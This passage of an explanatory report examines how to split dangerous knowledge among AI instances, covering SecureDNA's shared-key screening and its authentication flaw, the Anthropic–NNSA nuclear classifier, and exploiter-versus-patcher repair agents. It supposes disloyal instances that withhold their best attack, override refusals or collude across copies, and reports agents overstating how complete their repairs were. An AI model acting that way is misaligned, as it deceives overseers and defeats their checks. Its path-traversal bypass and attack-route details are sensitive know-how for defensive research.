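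Anyone who stole *k* could test guesses against both the orders and the hazard list. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several servers, using a method that Adi Shamir, one of the system's designers, published in 1979. Suppose any two of three servers should be enough. The designer draws a random straight line whose height at position 0 is the key, 4, and gives the three servers its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, one each. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. To require more than two servers, the designer uses a curve instead of a line.

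The servers never put their shares together. Each applies its own share to the blinded number, and the company's software combines the results. If the line in the toy version rises by 3 at each step, servers 1 and 2 return 12 and 13. Their product is 156, which again leaves a remainder of 18. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief has to break into enough of them between two replacements.

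Screening this way takes very little computing. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware for the key servers and database could screen the world's DNA synthesis for five years. They tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, all from listed hazards or their close relatives. More than a third of the denials were for relatives of a listed virus, and the claim that there were no random false alarms depends on counting these denials as correct. Nearly all of these relatives can also cause disease in humans or animals.

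### What each party can learn

| Party | What it can learn | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether any window matches | The rest of the list |
| One key server | How many windows the company is checking | The windows, their disguised forms and the list |
| Database server | The order's length, which disguised entries match, and possibly whether two orders have a part in common | The order and the hazards |
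| Curator | The hazards it adds to the list | Customers' orders |

The table applies only if all parties follow the procedure and an attacker controls fewer key servers than the threshold. A dishonest company could still submit guesses and note which ones match, so the key servers limit how many windows each company can check per day.

Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the full list in readable form. Scientists could each add a threat without revealing it to the servers or to one another. This would compartmentalize the list thoroughly, because even its contributors would know only their own entries. But the prototype contained only public hazards, and a more cautious plan in the same paper would let one approved curator see each new entry. Somebody also has to predict the altered versions and remove harmless matches, which is difficult without reading the sequences.

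The same division could apply to AI. An instance that processes orders could use the check as a tool without having the list in its context. Its weights would still contain published biology, so the system would hide only the unpublished hazards and which altered versions are on the list. An AI that curates the list would need much more trust, because it would read about new pathogens and work out which changes leave them dangerous.

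Hiding the list also doesn't stop a disloyal instance from making something on it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls an unlocked DNA synthesizer can skip the check. In their design, the database server's refusal is binding for desktop synthesizers but only advisory for large companies. The server also issues a signed, time-stamped record of each check. An operator using a less trustworthy AI could set the synthesizer to require a signed approval before it starts, so that the instance could not override a refusal.

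### The 2025 security analysis

A proof about the cryptography doesn't cover the software around it. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined about 64,000 lines of SecureDNA's code. They did not break the cryptography, but they found a flaw in how two computers prove their identities to each other. The DNA company could be sure which server it had reached, but the server could not be sure which company was asking.

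This mattered because the daily limits depend on who is asking. If an honest company connected to a corrupted server, that server could pose as the company to the other servers and use the company's daily limit to guess what is on the list. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration of the attack but rated the risk low, because an attacker would first have to corrupt a server or the system that certifies it, and the operators would probably notice the extra traffic.

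The flaw arose because each side signed a message that didn't fully specify whom it was for. In the repaired version, both sides sign a message that includes both identities and the code for that session. A program that searches for every possible kind of attack on such an exchange found none that worked against this version. SecureDNA adopted the repair in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines. Sherman and colleagues also found that the database's replies were not tied firmly enough to the questions. No one could exploit this in the existing software, but a future version might have allowed it.

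SecureDNA's team said it relies mainly on monitoring to catch people who try to extract the list. It considered keeping the list secret less important than keeping orders private, because most known hazards are already public. Secrecy matters mostly for a few recently discovered hazards and for the choice of altered versions. This resembles the keystone principle of protecting only the key pieces. Sherman and colleagues still regard the list's secrecy as an important goal, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret.

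### Computing any agreed function together

SecureDNA is a specialized example of a much more general result. In the 1980s Andrew Yao, who later helped design SecureDNA, showed how two parties could compute a function of their private inputs without revealing them. In his best-known example, two millionaires find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson extended the result to any number of parties. They showed that the parties can jointly compute any function that an ordinary computer can compute efficiently, and that each party learns only its own output and whatever it can infer from that output and its own input.

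Their method relies on the fact that a computer can evaluate any such function as a long series of XOR and AND operations on bits. XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1.

1. Each party splits every bit of its input into random shares whose XOR equals the bit, and gives one share to each party. A 1 split between two parties might become 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so neither share reveals anything by itself.
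2. To XOR two hidden bits, each party XORs its own shares. This takes no communication.
3. To AND two hidden bits, the parties exchange messages in a way that lets one of them pick up a value without revealing which one it picked. This is the expensive step.
4. At the end, they combine only the shares of the answer.

The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe. If all parties follow the procedure, the honest ones' inputs stay private even when all the others combine what they have seen to try to learn more. If some parties may deviate from the procedure, the original result guarantees that everyone gets an answer only when a majority are honest. Many faster systems, including SecureDNA's key servers, also assume that fewer than a set number of parties collude. That assumption is reasonable for simple programs run by independent organizations,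 but weaker for copies of one AI model, which may share the same bad aims.

The theorem also doesn't limit what the answer itself reveals. If three instances jointly compute the shortest attack route through a hospital, whoever receives the answer knows the route.

### The cost of running a language model this way

A language model is also a fixed calculation, so in principle several parties could run one on their combined information without any of them seeing all of it. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) collects results from 62 systems for running models on hidden inputs. The table shows the time to produce one token for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the projected time for a 70-billion-parameter model.

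| System | 7–13 billion, published | 70 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a trusted helper, setup not counted | 23–38 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee: two parties | 14 minutes | about 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS: encrypted input, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | about 8 minutes |

An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds, so the hidden versions are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. At PUMA's projected speed, a 300-token report would take more than five days. The systems make different assumptions, so the rows are not a ranking. SIGMA's time, for instance, doesn't account for about 1.4 terabytes of setup data for each 70-billion-parameter run. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues considered only one directly comparable.

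The size of models that can be run with full cryptographic protection has also stalled. The largest standard model run this way, in 2024, has 13 billion parameters, while leading models have more than a trillion. Smaller models are more practical. According to *SecureRouter* (2026), a basic version of BERT, an older model often used for sorting text, normally takes less than a second but can take more than a minute when its inputs are hidden. That delay might be acceptable for checking an occasional high-risk order.

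Protected hardware is a much faster alternative. It runs a model in a sealed part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot inspect, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites measured slowdowns below 7%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that such hardware is currently the only practical way to protect a large model's data. However, the parties must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof.

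Both methods hide the inputs from the people and computers that take part, but not from the language model, which uses all of them at once. If the model's aims are wrong, it can use the complete attack model to choose a harmful answer, and monitoring is harder because the operator can't read what it is working on. Hidden computation doesn't remove the need to trust the model, so it is most useful for compartments when the function is a simple program that people have checked, such as SecureDNA's comparison.

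### A nuclear classifier built from shareable indicators

Some dangers are too varied to list exactly but still have recognizable signs. An agency that knows about such a danger can share these signs, called indicators, without revealing the secrets behind them. For example, it might advise a hospital to block an internet address without saying that an informer in a criminal gang supplied it. The AI instance that blocks the address learns almost nothing about the gang or the informer.

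Anthropic used this approach with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA has classified knowledge of which questions would help somebody build a weapon, and Anthropic has its users' private conversations with Claude. Neither could freely share its information with the other. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

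1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment.
2. The agency wrote a list of risk indicators at a level of classification that let it share them with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier and generated artificial test prompts, using examples from NNSA.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

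Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA could check the results without reading users' conversations, and Anthropic could correct mistakes without learning the classified reasons. In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms among 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even a much lower rate matters in real use, because harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would flag about 95 harmful conversations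 and 1,000 harmless ones.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system that summarizes several flagged conversations together recognized them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

The false alarms show that when an indicator is shared without the reasons behind it, whoever applies it can't easily tell when it has stopped meaning what its author intended. Staff at Oak Ridge similarly could not adapt safety rules that nobody had explained. In this case, correcting the mistake took more context about the conversations but no more knowledge of weapons. A precise indicator can also reveal what its author is worried about, so the author has to review it before sharing it.

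Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier accomplishes much. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarizes her argument that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. This is a fair objection to the claim that the classifier guards classified facts inside Claude. But models can combine published facts to infer things that no single document contains, and Anthropic can't recognize a nuclear secret that Claude has inferred. NNSA can, so Anthropic has a reason to use the agency's indicators even if the training data contained nothing classified.

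### Dangers that a list cannot catch

A lookup finds only what is already on the list. Baum and colleagues expect protein-design tools to gradually weaken DNA screening, because a new design could do the same harm as a known one without resembling it. They suggest that tool providers log hazardous designs so that the curator can add them to the list. For a sequence that nobody has logged, the screener would have to predict its effects, but *Is that DNA dangerous* notes that biologists can't yet predict what a single sequence will do in an unfamiliar organism. Better cryptography would not help with this.

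The other weakness is that a screener who checks items separately can miss a hazard spread across several of them. SecureDNA's short windows partly address this, since a piece of a listed virus still contains listed windows. They don't help with an unlisted hazard that arrives as several orders, each harmless by itself. Recognizing it would require someone to compare orders, perhaps from different companies, and SecureDNA's privacy protections make that difficult.

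Baum and colleagues propose a compromise for investigations after a disaster. Companies would keep disguised records of their orders, and trusted parties would each hold a share of the old keys. If a new hazard appeared, those parties could release the keys and check past orders against it. Because the records would stay unreadable until then, the scheme could help investigators find the source of an attack but would not prevent the first one.

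If a curator had specified which combinations of orders are suspicious, a program could also look for them before any disaster, without showing the orders to anyone. This works only for questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't suit investigating an intrusion, where each question depends on the last answer.

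## Repairing software flaws with attack and repair work separated

A tester can check a software repair by rerunning the input that used to trigger the flaw. An ordinary program can do this without understanding the attack. But other inputs may still trigger the flaw after the repair, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Finding them takes an attacker's skill, so some researchers now assign attack and repair to separate AI agents.

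Separating attack work from repair work might produce better repairs, and it might also leave some of the agents knowing less about the attack. A system can have the first benefit without the second. The experiments below provide fairly good evidence of better repairs. None was designed to keep the repairing agent ignorant of the attack, so evidence for the second benefit has to come from what each agent happened to see.

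### How much of the attack a repairer can see

A *proof of vulnerability* is an input or test that demonstrably triggers a software flaw. Repairers often have to work without one. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreRepair*, cite a count of 75,807 publicly catalogued flaws, of which only 4.1% had a public proof within a year of disclosure. A designer can choose among roughly four levels of information:

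| Level | What the repairer receives | What this reveals about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The function that contains the flaw | Only what the repairer can work out from the code |
| Description | The type of flaw, and perhaps the path that hostile input takes through the program | The attack in outline |
| Proof of vulnerability | An input or test that triggers the flaw | One working trigger |
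| Fresh attacks | A new proof whenever one gets past an attempted repair | Several triggers, and what each repair missed |

Even the last level covers only one flaw, which on the small hospital's network is usually one step in an attack route rather than a complete attack model.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repair a flaw better when told where it is. They used five programs whose flaws had no published fix, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. Hints about the location raised the average repair score by 0.11 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, in three of the programs and made no difference in the other two. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the hints improved one repair out of nine. Without the hint, that repair stopped the original attack but missed related ones.

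Naming the type of flaw seems to help even less. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), it helped two models slightly and either made no difference to the others or made them worse.

A designer can also turn the attack into repair instructions. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent slightly alters a known proof of the flaw to produce some inputs that still trigger it and others that don't. A second agent compares how the program runs in the two cases, then writes a specification for a repair agent. For one flaw, the program worked with 62 arguments and failed with 63, so the specification required the repair agent to make sure there was enough memory before using it. With these specifications, the share of repairs that passed the benchmark's tests rose from 48.0% to 74.8%.

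The specification is easier to use than a raw proof, but it isn't much safer to share. It gives the values on both sides of the boundary, so anyone who reads it knows that 63 arguments trigger the flaw.

Passing the tests was also weak evidence that a repair was correct. With stored experience from earlier repairs, the full system produced repairs that passed the tests for 184 of 200 flaws in a typical run. Two reviewers examined those 184 repairs and judged 107 correct. Of the rest, 44 were incomplete or stopped only the supplied proof, and 33 blocked the attack by breaking legitimate uses of the program.

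### A repair that lasted nine years

The history of plexus-utils, a code library that many Java projects use, shows how a sensible repair can fail in this way. It is the main example in *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026).

The library unpacks archives into a folder. A malicious archive could contain a file whose name included an instruction to go up one level, which made the library write the file outside that folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the full path of the folder. This stopped the reported attack and versions that went up several levels.

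However, the check compared characters instead of whole folder names. If the permitted folder is called "reports", the path of a neighboring folder, "reports-old", begins with the same characters, so an archive could still write files there. The developers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a separator after the folder's name. By then someone else had independently discovered it, and it had its own entry in the public catalogue, CVE-2025-67030.

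The 2016 developers had understood the type of flaw and put the check in the right place. Rerunning the original proof would have confirmed that their repair worked. To find the mistake, somebody had to look at the repaired code and ask how to get around it.

### Attacking each repair in turn

Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch, which checks this after every repair. It uses two AI agents (an exploiter and a patcher) and an ordinary program that runs their work and determines whether it succeeded.

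1. The exploiter receives a description of the flaw, including the suspected path of hostile input, and writes a proof. The program runs the proof to confirm that it works.
2. The patcher receives the description and the proof, and changes the code until the proof fails.
3. The exploiter receives the repaired code and looks for a different attack that uses the same flaw.
4. If the program confirms a new attack, the patcher has to block that one too. This continues for up to four rounds.
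5. The program runs all the proofs again and checks that the software's normal functions still work. Two people then review the repair.

The program distinguishes a blocked attack from an inconclusive run, such as one that timed out, because otherwise a patcher could appear to succeed by breaking the test. It also undoes any change the exploiter makes to the product's code and any change the patcher makes to the proofs.

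Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 runs (41%), the exploiter found another working attack after the patcher had blocked the first. It found 68 of these further attacks, and four runs were still producing new ones when they reached the limit. The program confirmed that each attack worked but not that it was truly different from earlier ones, so 41% is an upper bound. With three other models, the figure ranged from 31% to 47%.

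To score the finished repairs, the researchers wrote proofs that neither agent ever saw. The official fixes blocked 324 of these and missed another 66. The table shows the average share that each method blocked:

| Attacks used for scoring | One agent, one attempt, no proof | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that the official fix missed | 42.1% | 62.5% |

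The gains came from a minority of the flaws. On the first measure, P2Patch did better on 17 flaws, worse on 3 and equally well on 81. It also cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt.

Heldt and colleagues found the same weakness with flaws that were not public. After a defender had stopped the original attack, at least one other attack worked in 92 of 524 tests, some of them on unfinished repairs. In a stricter contest, where the attacker could read each repair before responding, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, although this count includes repairs that failed because they broke the software. Agents also overrated their own work. Of the 12 repairs on these programs that agents described as complete and that had a known score, 9 earned less than full marks.

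P2Patch is therefore good evidence for dividing the labor, but it doesn't withhold threat knowledge from the patcher, which receives every successful attack. The exploiter also sees the repaired code, so both agents know the software flaw thoroughly by the end. They also run on the same model, so they probably share any fault in their aims.

### What the proof contributes

A proof can inform the repairer and test the result. A compartment could withhold the proof from the repairer and still let a program use it as a test, so it matters which use produces the benefit.

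Iranmanesh and colleagues separated the effect of the first proof from that of the later attacks. On attacks that the official fix blocks, the first proof raised coverage by 2.7 percentage points and the later attacks added 3.8. On attacks the official fix had missed, the first proof raised coverage by 5.0 points and the later attacks added 15.4. Only the gains from the later attacks were statistically detectable, partly because the scoring counts a flaw as zero if the exploiter never writes a working proof.

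Seeing a proof can even narrow a repair. In hutool, another Java library that unpacks archives, the patcher focused on the path that its proof used, and the finished repair blocked only 20% of the held-out attacks that the official fix stops. The agent without a proof repaired a broader set of paths and blocked 80% of those attacks. The exploiter found no second attack in this case, so nothing prompted the patcher to widen its repair.

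Tran and colleagues compared an earlier system, LoopRepair, with and without a proof on 35 flaws in C programs. As *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) explains, LoopRepair tells the model which places in the code to change, then ranks the attempted repairs by tracing how hostile input moves through the program. It uses the best attempt as the starting point for the next. Tran and colleagues also tested an ordinary single agent without a proof:

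| System | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair with a proof | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| LoopRepair without a proof | 31.4% | 45.7% |
| Single agent without a proof | 48.6% | 57.1% |

With a proof, LoopRepair repaired six more flaws using one model and two more using the other. But the version without a proof also couldn't test and refine its repairs, and submitted the first one that compiled, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the attack. The single agent did at least as well without a proof as LoopRepair did with one, so a repairer that can explore the code may not need to see a proof.

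These percentages also count any repair that blocks the benchmark's proof, and the benchmark does not test normal functions. In LoopRepair's original evaluation, only 15 of the 27 repairs that passed the available checks were correct.

### Dividing the investigation

Tran and colleagues' own system, ExploreRepair, divides the work of understanding the flaw among three agents. All three receive the same code and the location of the flaw, but no description or proof. One follows the connections between parts of the program, one works out what the developers intended, and one tries to write its own proof. Each then proposes a repair.

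An AI model summarizes each investigation. One aggregator writes a repair from the three summaries, and another writes a repair from the three proposed repairs. A final aggregator compares these two repairs and produces the one the system submits.

ExploreRepair succeeded on 39.6% of 169 flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go programs when it used GPT-5.6-Luna, and on 71.6% when it used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A single agent with all three methods succeeded on 30.8% and 53.3%, respectively. That was slightly worse than an ordinary agent with none of them, so giving one agent more methods didn't help by itself.

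Combining the findings produced repairs that no investigator had found, 3 with the first model and 11 with the second. One fixed a flaw in Django, a framework for building websites, which failed to check certain names before using them in a database command. The program had a simple path and a complex path, and neither made the check. One investigator protected the complex path, another added a check in a different function, and the third extended the list of forbidden characters. None of these stopped the attack, which used the simple path. The aggregator that read the summaries looked at the code again, noticed the missing check and added it.

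Combining findings can also lose a correct answer. A flaw in the chat software Synapse let members of a group see details of private rooms they hadn't joined. One investigator correctly restricted each room's details to people in that room. The other two thought belonging to the group was enough, and all three aggregators adopted the majority's mistake.

The comparison did not match computing effort. Each phase had a limit of 1,800 seconds per flaw, but ExploreRepair runs six agents, plus the summaries, while the single agent makes one attempt. At least one of the three investigators found a working repair in 40.8% of cases with the first model and 72.2% with the second. ExploreRepair's final results are just below these figures, so much of its advantage could come from making three attempts and choosing well among them.

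Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched the time more carefully in *EviRepair*, giving both their system and ordinary single agents five hours per flaw. With the model GLM-5.2, their system repaired 73.0% of 230 flaws and a single agent repaired 60.9%. Using one agent for diagnosis and several for repair gave 69.1%, while using several for diagnosis and one for repair gave 67.8%. Some of EviRepair's agents work in parallel, so equal time doesn't mean equal computation, but the result makes it more likely that dividing the work itself helps.

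EviRepair mainly adds a review of the evidence before anyone writes a repair. Three analysts work separately on how hostile input reaches the flaw, how to reproduce the attack, and which inputs the repaired program should reject or accept. A reviewer reruns the attack and checks that all three analysts are describing the same flaw. If something is missing, the reviewer sends the responsible analyst a specific request. Agreement among the analysts doesn't count as evidence, a rule that might have helped with Synapse.

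Both systems still bring the knowledge together. ExploreRepair's final aggregator receives both proposed repairs, summaries of the reasoning behind them and all the code. EviRepair gives the agents that make the repair one document with the cause, the attack path and the working proof, so the repairer starts with a more complete account of the attack than any analyst had. These systems withhold some information, but only to keep judgments independent. For example, EviRepair's final reviewer doesn't receive the repairer's reasoning.

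One of Tran and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to compartmentalizing threat knowledge. An aggregator that saw the proposed repairs but not the summaries succeeded in 37.3% and 69.2% of cases, about two points below the full system. An agent that combines repairs may therefore need little of the investigators' evidence about the attack. But the aggregator could still read all the code, and the proposed repairs gave clues to what was wrong.

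### Testing a repair without showing the attack

These results suggest an arrangement that would tell the repairer less than any of these systems do:

1. The exploiter writes its proofs in a separate compartment that the repairer can't read.
2. The repairer receives the location of the flaw, the rule that the code should enforce, and the normal functions it must preserve.
3. An ordinary program runs all the proofs against each repair. It reports only that every attack failed, that at least one worked, or that the test was inconclusive.
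4. After a set number of failed repairs, someone more trusted decides whether to reveal more.

An answer with three possible values conveys at most 1.6 bits, so ten answers convey at most 16 bits, the size of two characters of text. In the plexus-utils case, the rule would be to write nothing outside the chosen folder. A repairer whose fix compared characters would learn that an attack still worked, but would have to discover the neighboring folder itself. If it couldn't, any useful hint about folder names would reveal most of the attack.

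None of these experiments tested such an arrangement. P2Patch's later attacks clearly helped, but its patcher saw them in full, so the benefit might shrink if the patcher received only the test result.

The larger problem is that the repairer has to read the faulty code. ExploreRepair's third investigator had to construct a proof from only the code and a location, and a capable repairer could often do the same. Withholding the exploiter's proofs still keeps a ready-made collection of attacks from anyone who captures the repairer, but it protects much less against a repairer that is itself disloyal.

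A designer could also choose a repairer with little skill at attacking. Heldt and colleagues gave several models the same 209 public flaws to attack and to repair. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs, compared with 201 attacks and 178 repairs for GPT-5.5. On the five programs with unpublished flaws, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attacking and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 0.04, yet both scored 0.22 for repairing. The repair scores on those five programs are low and the sample is small, but the results suggest that a designer can give up a good deal of attacking skill without losing much ability to repair.

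Restricting how much code the repairer sees is riskier. One of ContraFix's incomplete repairs added a check to the function that the proof used but not to several related functions that needed the same check. A repairer that could see only that function could not have protected the others.

Compartments are therefore likely to work better between flaws than within a single flaw. The instance repairing the hospital's upload page can learn everything about that page, because the working assumption is already that outsiders can probably reach the web server. It doesn't need to know about the file server, the backups or the other four weaknesses. An instance repairing a widely used library also doesn't need a list of the organizations that run it.

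The exploiter needs more trust than the repairer because it produces working attacks. If its aims are wrong, it can withhold the best one and report that it found nothing. Giving each exploiter only one flaw limits what it can withhold, but large AI programs for finding flaws collect many proofs in one place. The section on the joined picture discusses this problem.

### Repairs as carriers of threat knowledge

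*PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) and *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) both found that a published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes.

This limits how long a compartment around a flaw can last. *PoCEvolve* also examined 26,803 catalogued flaws with public repairs and found that 97.1% of the repairs came before the flaw was publicly disclosed, by a median of 18 days. During that time, someone who reads the repair carefully may know more about the flaw than the people who still need to install the repair. Once the repair is public, installing it quickly matters more than keeping the proof secret.

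The same thing can happen inside a compartmented system. Hiding the proof from an instance that reviews the repair achieves little if the instance can compare the old code with the new. An instance that installs updates has less need to read them, so the operator can give it a command that installs an update without showing it the contents. A repository's history needs the same protection as the hospital's ticket history, because old flaws recorded in the repository may still exist on machines nobody has updated.

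If the hospital wrote the upload page itself, it doesn't have to publish the repair, so the corrected code can stay with the instances that wrote and tested it.

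## Investigating intrusions and finding attack routes from scattered pieces

An AI instance can repair the hospital's upload page without knowing anything about the backups. But someone first has to work out that this page is the weakness to repair, and after a break-in someone has to work out what the intruder did. Both jobs require combining facts that compartments are meant to keep apart. When a fixed rule determines how to combine them, a program can do it, so no AI instance has to see them together. Tracing an intruder is harder to divide among instances because each finding determines what to look for next.

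### Finding the key weakness while the instances stay separate

In the small hospital's network, both routes to the backups start with weakness 1. If three instances receive weaknesses {1}, {2,4} and {3,5} respectively, none of them can detect this.

The instances can still find out whether an attacker could reach the backups, if each one passes on only the names of reachable machines:

1. The instance with weakness 1 starts from the internet and reports the web server.
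2. The instance with weaknesses 2 and 4 receives that name and reports the file server and an administrator's workstation.
3. The instance with weaknesses 3 and 5 receives those two names and finds that an attacker could reach the backups.

The last instance doesn't learn how an attacker would reach the file server or the workstation. In a larger network, the routes wouldn't follow the order of the compartments, so the instances would have to keep taking turns until a full round added no new machines.

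To choose a repair, the operator removes one weakness at a time and runs the relay again:

| Weakness closed | File server reachable? | Workstation reachable? | Backups reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

Closing weakness 1 is the only repair that protects the backups. The operator can now tell an instance to make that repair, which reveals the key weakness to the instance but not the attack routes.

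However, the reruns leak more than the first run. The last instance sees the two middle columns of the table. Even if nobody tells it which weakness is missing from each run, it sees that both machines drop out in one run and only one drops out in each of two others. It can infer that the routes share an early step and then split, which is what the designer most wanted to hide. It is safer for the instances to record their links in a fixed form and leave the reruns to an ordinary program, or to the kind of secure joint computation described in the section on screening.

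If a phishing email could also take an attacker straight to the workstation, no single repair would block all three routes. The program would have to look for pairs of repairs, and four of the 15 possible pairs would work. With 1,000 weaknesses there would be 499,500 pairs, but standard algorithms for cutting a network can find the smallest set of repairs without trying every pair.

All of this depends on somebody having defined the question beforehand. Every weakness is recorded in the form "from this machine to that one", which the program is written to process. If an administrator uses the same password on two machines and nobody has recorded this as a link, the program will miss it.

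### How much the compartments must tell each other

Andrew Yao founded the theory of *communication complexity* in 1979. It is about the smallest number of bits two parties must exchange to complete a calculation when each holds part of the input, regardless of how much computing each does alone.

In 1988 András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and György Turán worked out how much two parties must communicate when a network's links are divided between them. To decide with certainty whether one machine connects to another, or whether the whole network is connected, the parties must in the worst case exchange a number of bits proportional to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of machines.

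With two instances, the relay does about this well, because it names each machine at most once. Picking out one machine among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a relay that names all of them needs roughly 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, to produce a one-bit answer. That is very little data, but an attacker would find a list of every machine they can reach very useful.

The theorem means that no summary can shrink the exchange to a few bits on every network. A reply with three possible values was enough to report the test of a software repair, but it can't be enough here. The theorem still allows secrecy, because it sets a minimum on how much the parties must send, not on how much they must learn. Secure joint computation sends many more bits than the relay but reveals only the answer.

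### AI agents that pool their data

Instead of following a fixed procedure, the instances could discuss their pieces and decide for themselves what to pass on. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested how well AI agents do this when nothing is secret. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents, which could use direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. In 1,620 experiments with three models, the best one, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Its results depended heavily on how the pieces fitted together:

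| What the task requires | Example | Success rate of DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | Find the largest number that anyone holds | 62.0% |
| Exchanges between neighbors | Keep a running total from one agent to the next | 35.1% |
| Combining pieces when any of them may matter | Sort everybody's numbers into one list | 11.7% |

Two tasks in the last group resemble the search for attack routes, because each agent holds some of the links in a network. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 31.3% of the time when the agents had to identify the network's connected parts. It never succeeded when they had to find distances through the network, whichever method of communication they used.

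Dividing the data caused much of this difficulty. On the hardest group of tasks, one agent running GPT-OSS-120B solved 60% when it received all the data intended for a team of ten, while the team itself solved 9%. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others when it answered. In 29% of the runs, agents received everything they needed but miscalculated.

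All three models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But each task also has an exact solution, which the benchmark's software calculates to mark the answers. When a question is as precise as "is there a route from here to there?", an operator should answer it with a program instead of a conversation.

### Facts that nobody asks for

Many questions in an investigation are less precise. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied such questions in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using the *hidden profile*, a design psychologists introduced in 1985. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone in a group shares point to the wrong choice. The right choice becomes clear only when the members combine facts each of them holds alone, and nobody knows which facts the others are missing.

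In one task, four agents decide where to send people during an evacuation. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out West City only when combined. The other two agents hold facts about a supply truck and a fire that rule out the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway.

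Li and colleagues tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks of this kind. When the facts were divided among a group of agents, the group chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. People have the same problem to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human accuracy was 38.5% after a group discussion and 60.4% when each person had every fact from the start. The benchmark is deliberately hard because the shared facts are misleading. The scattered traces of an intrusion may only be incomplete, so compartments may reduce accuracy less in practice.

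The next experiments looked for the cause, using 18 tasks and two models:

| Kind of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The bottom row shows that the agents could reason well once they had the facts. They failed because they didn't consider what others might know but hadn't mentioned. Weaker groups agreed on an answer before the important facts came out, while agents in stronger groups said when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

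The structured discussion makes up for this without telling the agents that their information differs. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarizes the best evidence and the remaining doubts. Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, raising accuracy to only 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

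Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points among three agents but by less than one point among seven, though the tasks differed. Dividing threat knowledge more finely may therefore make it much harder to reassemble.

### Remedies that remove the separation

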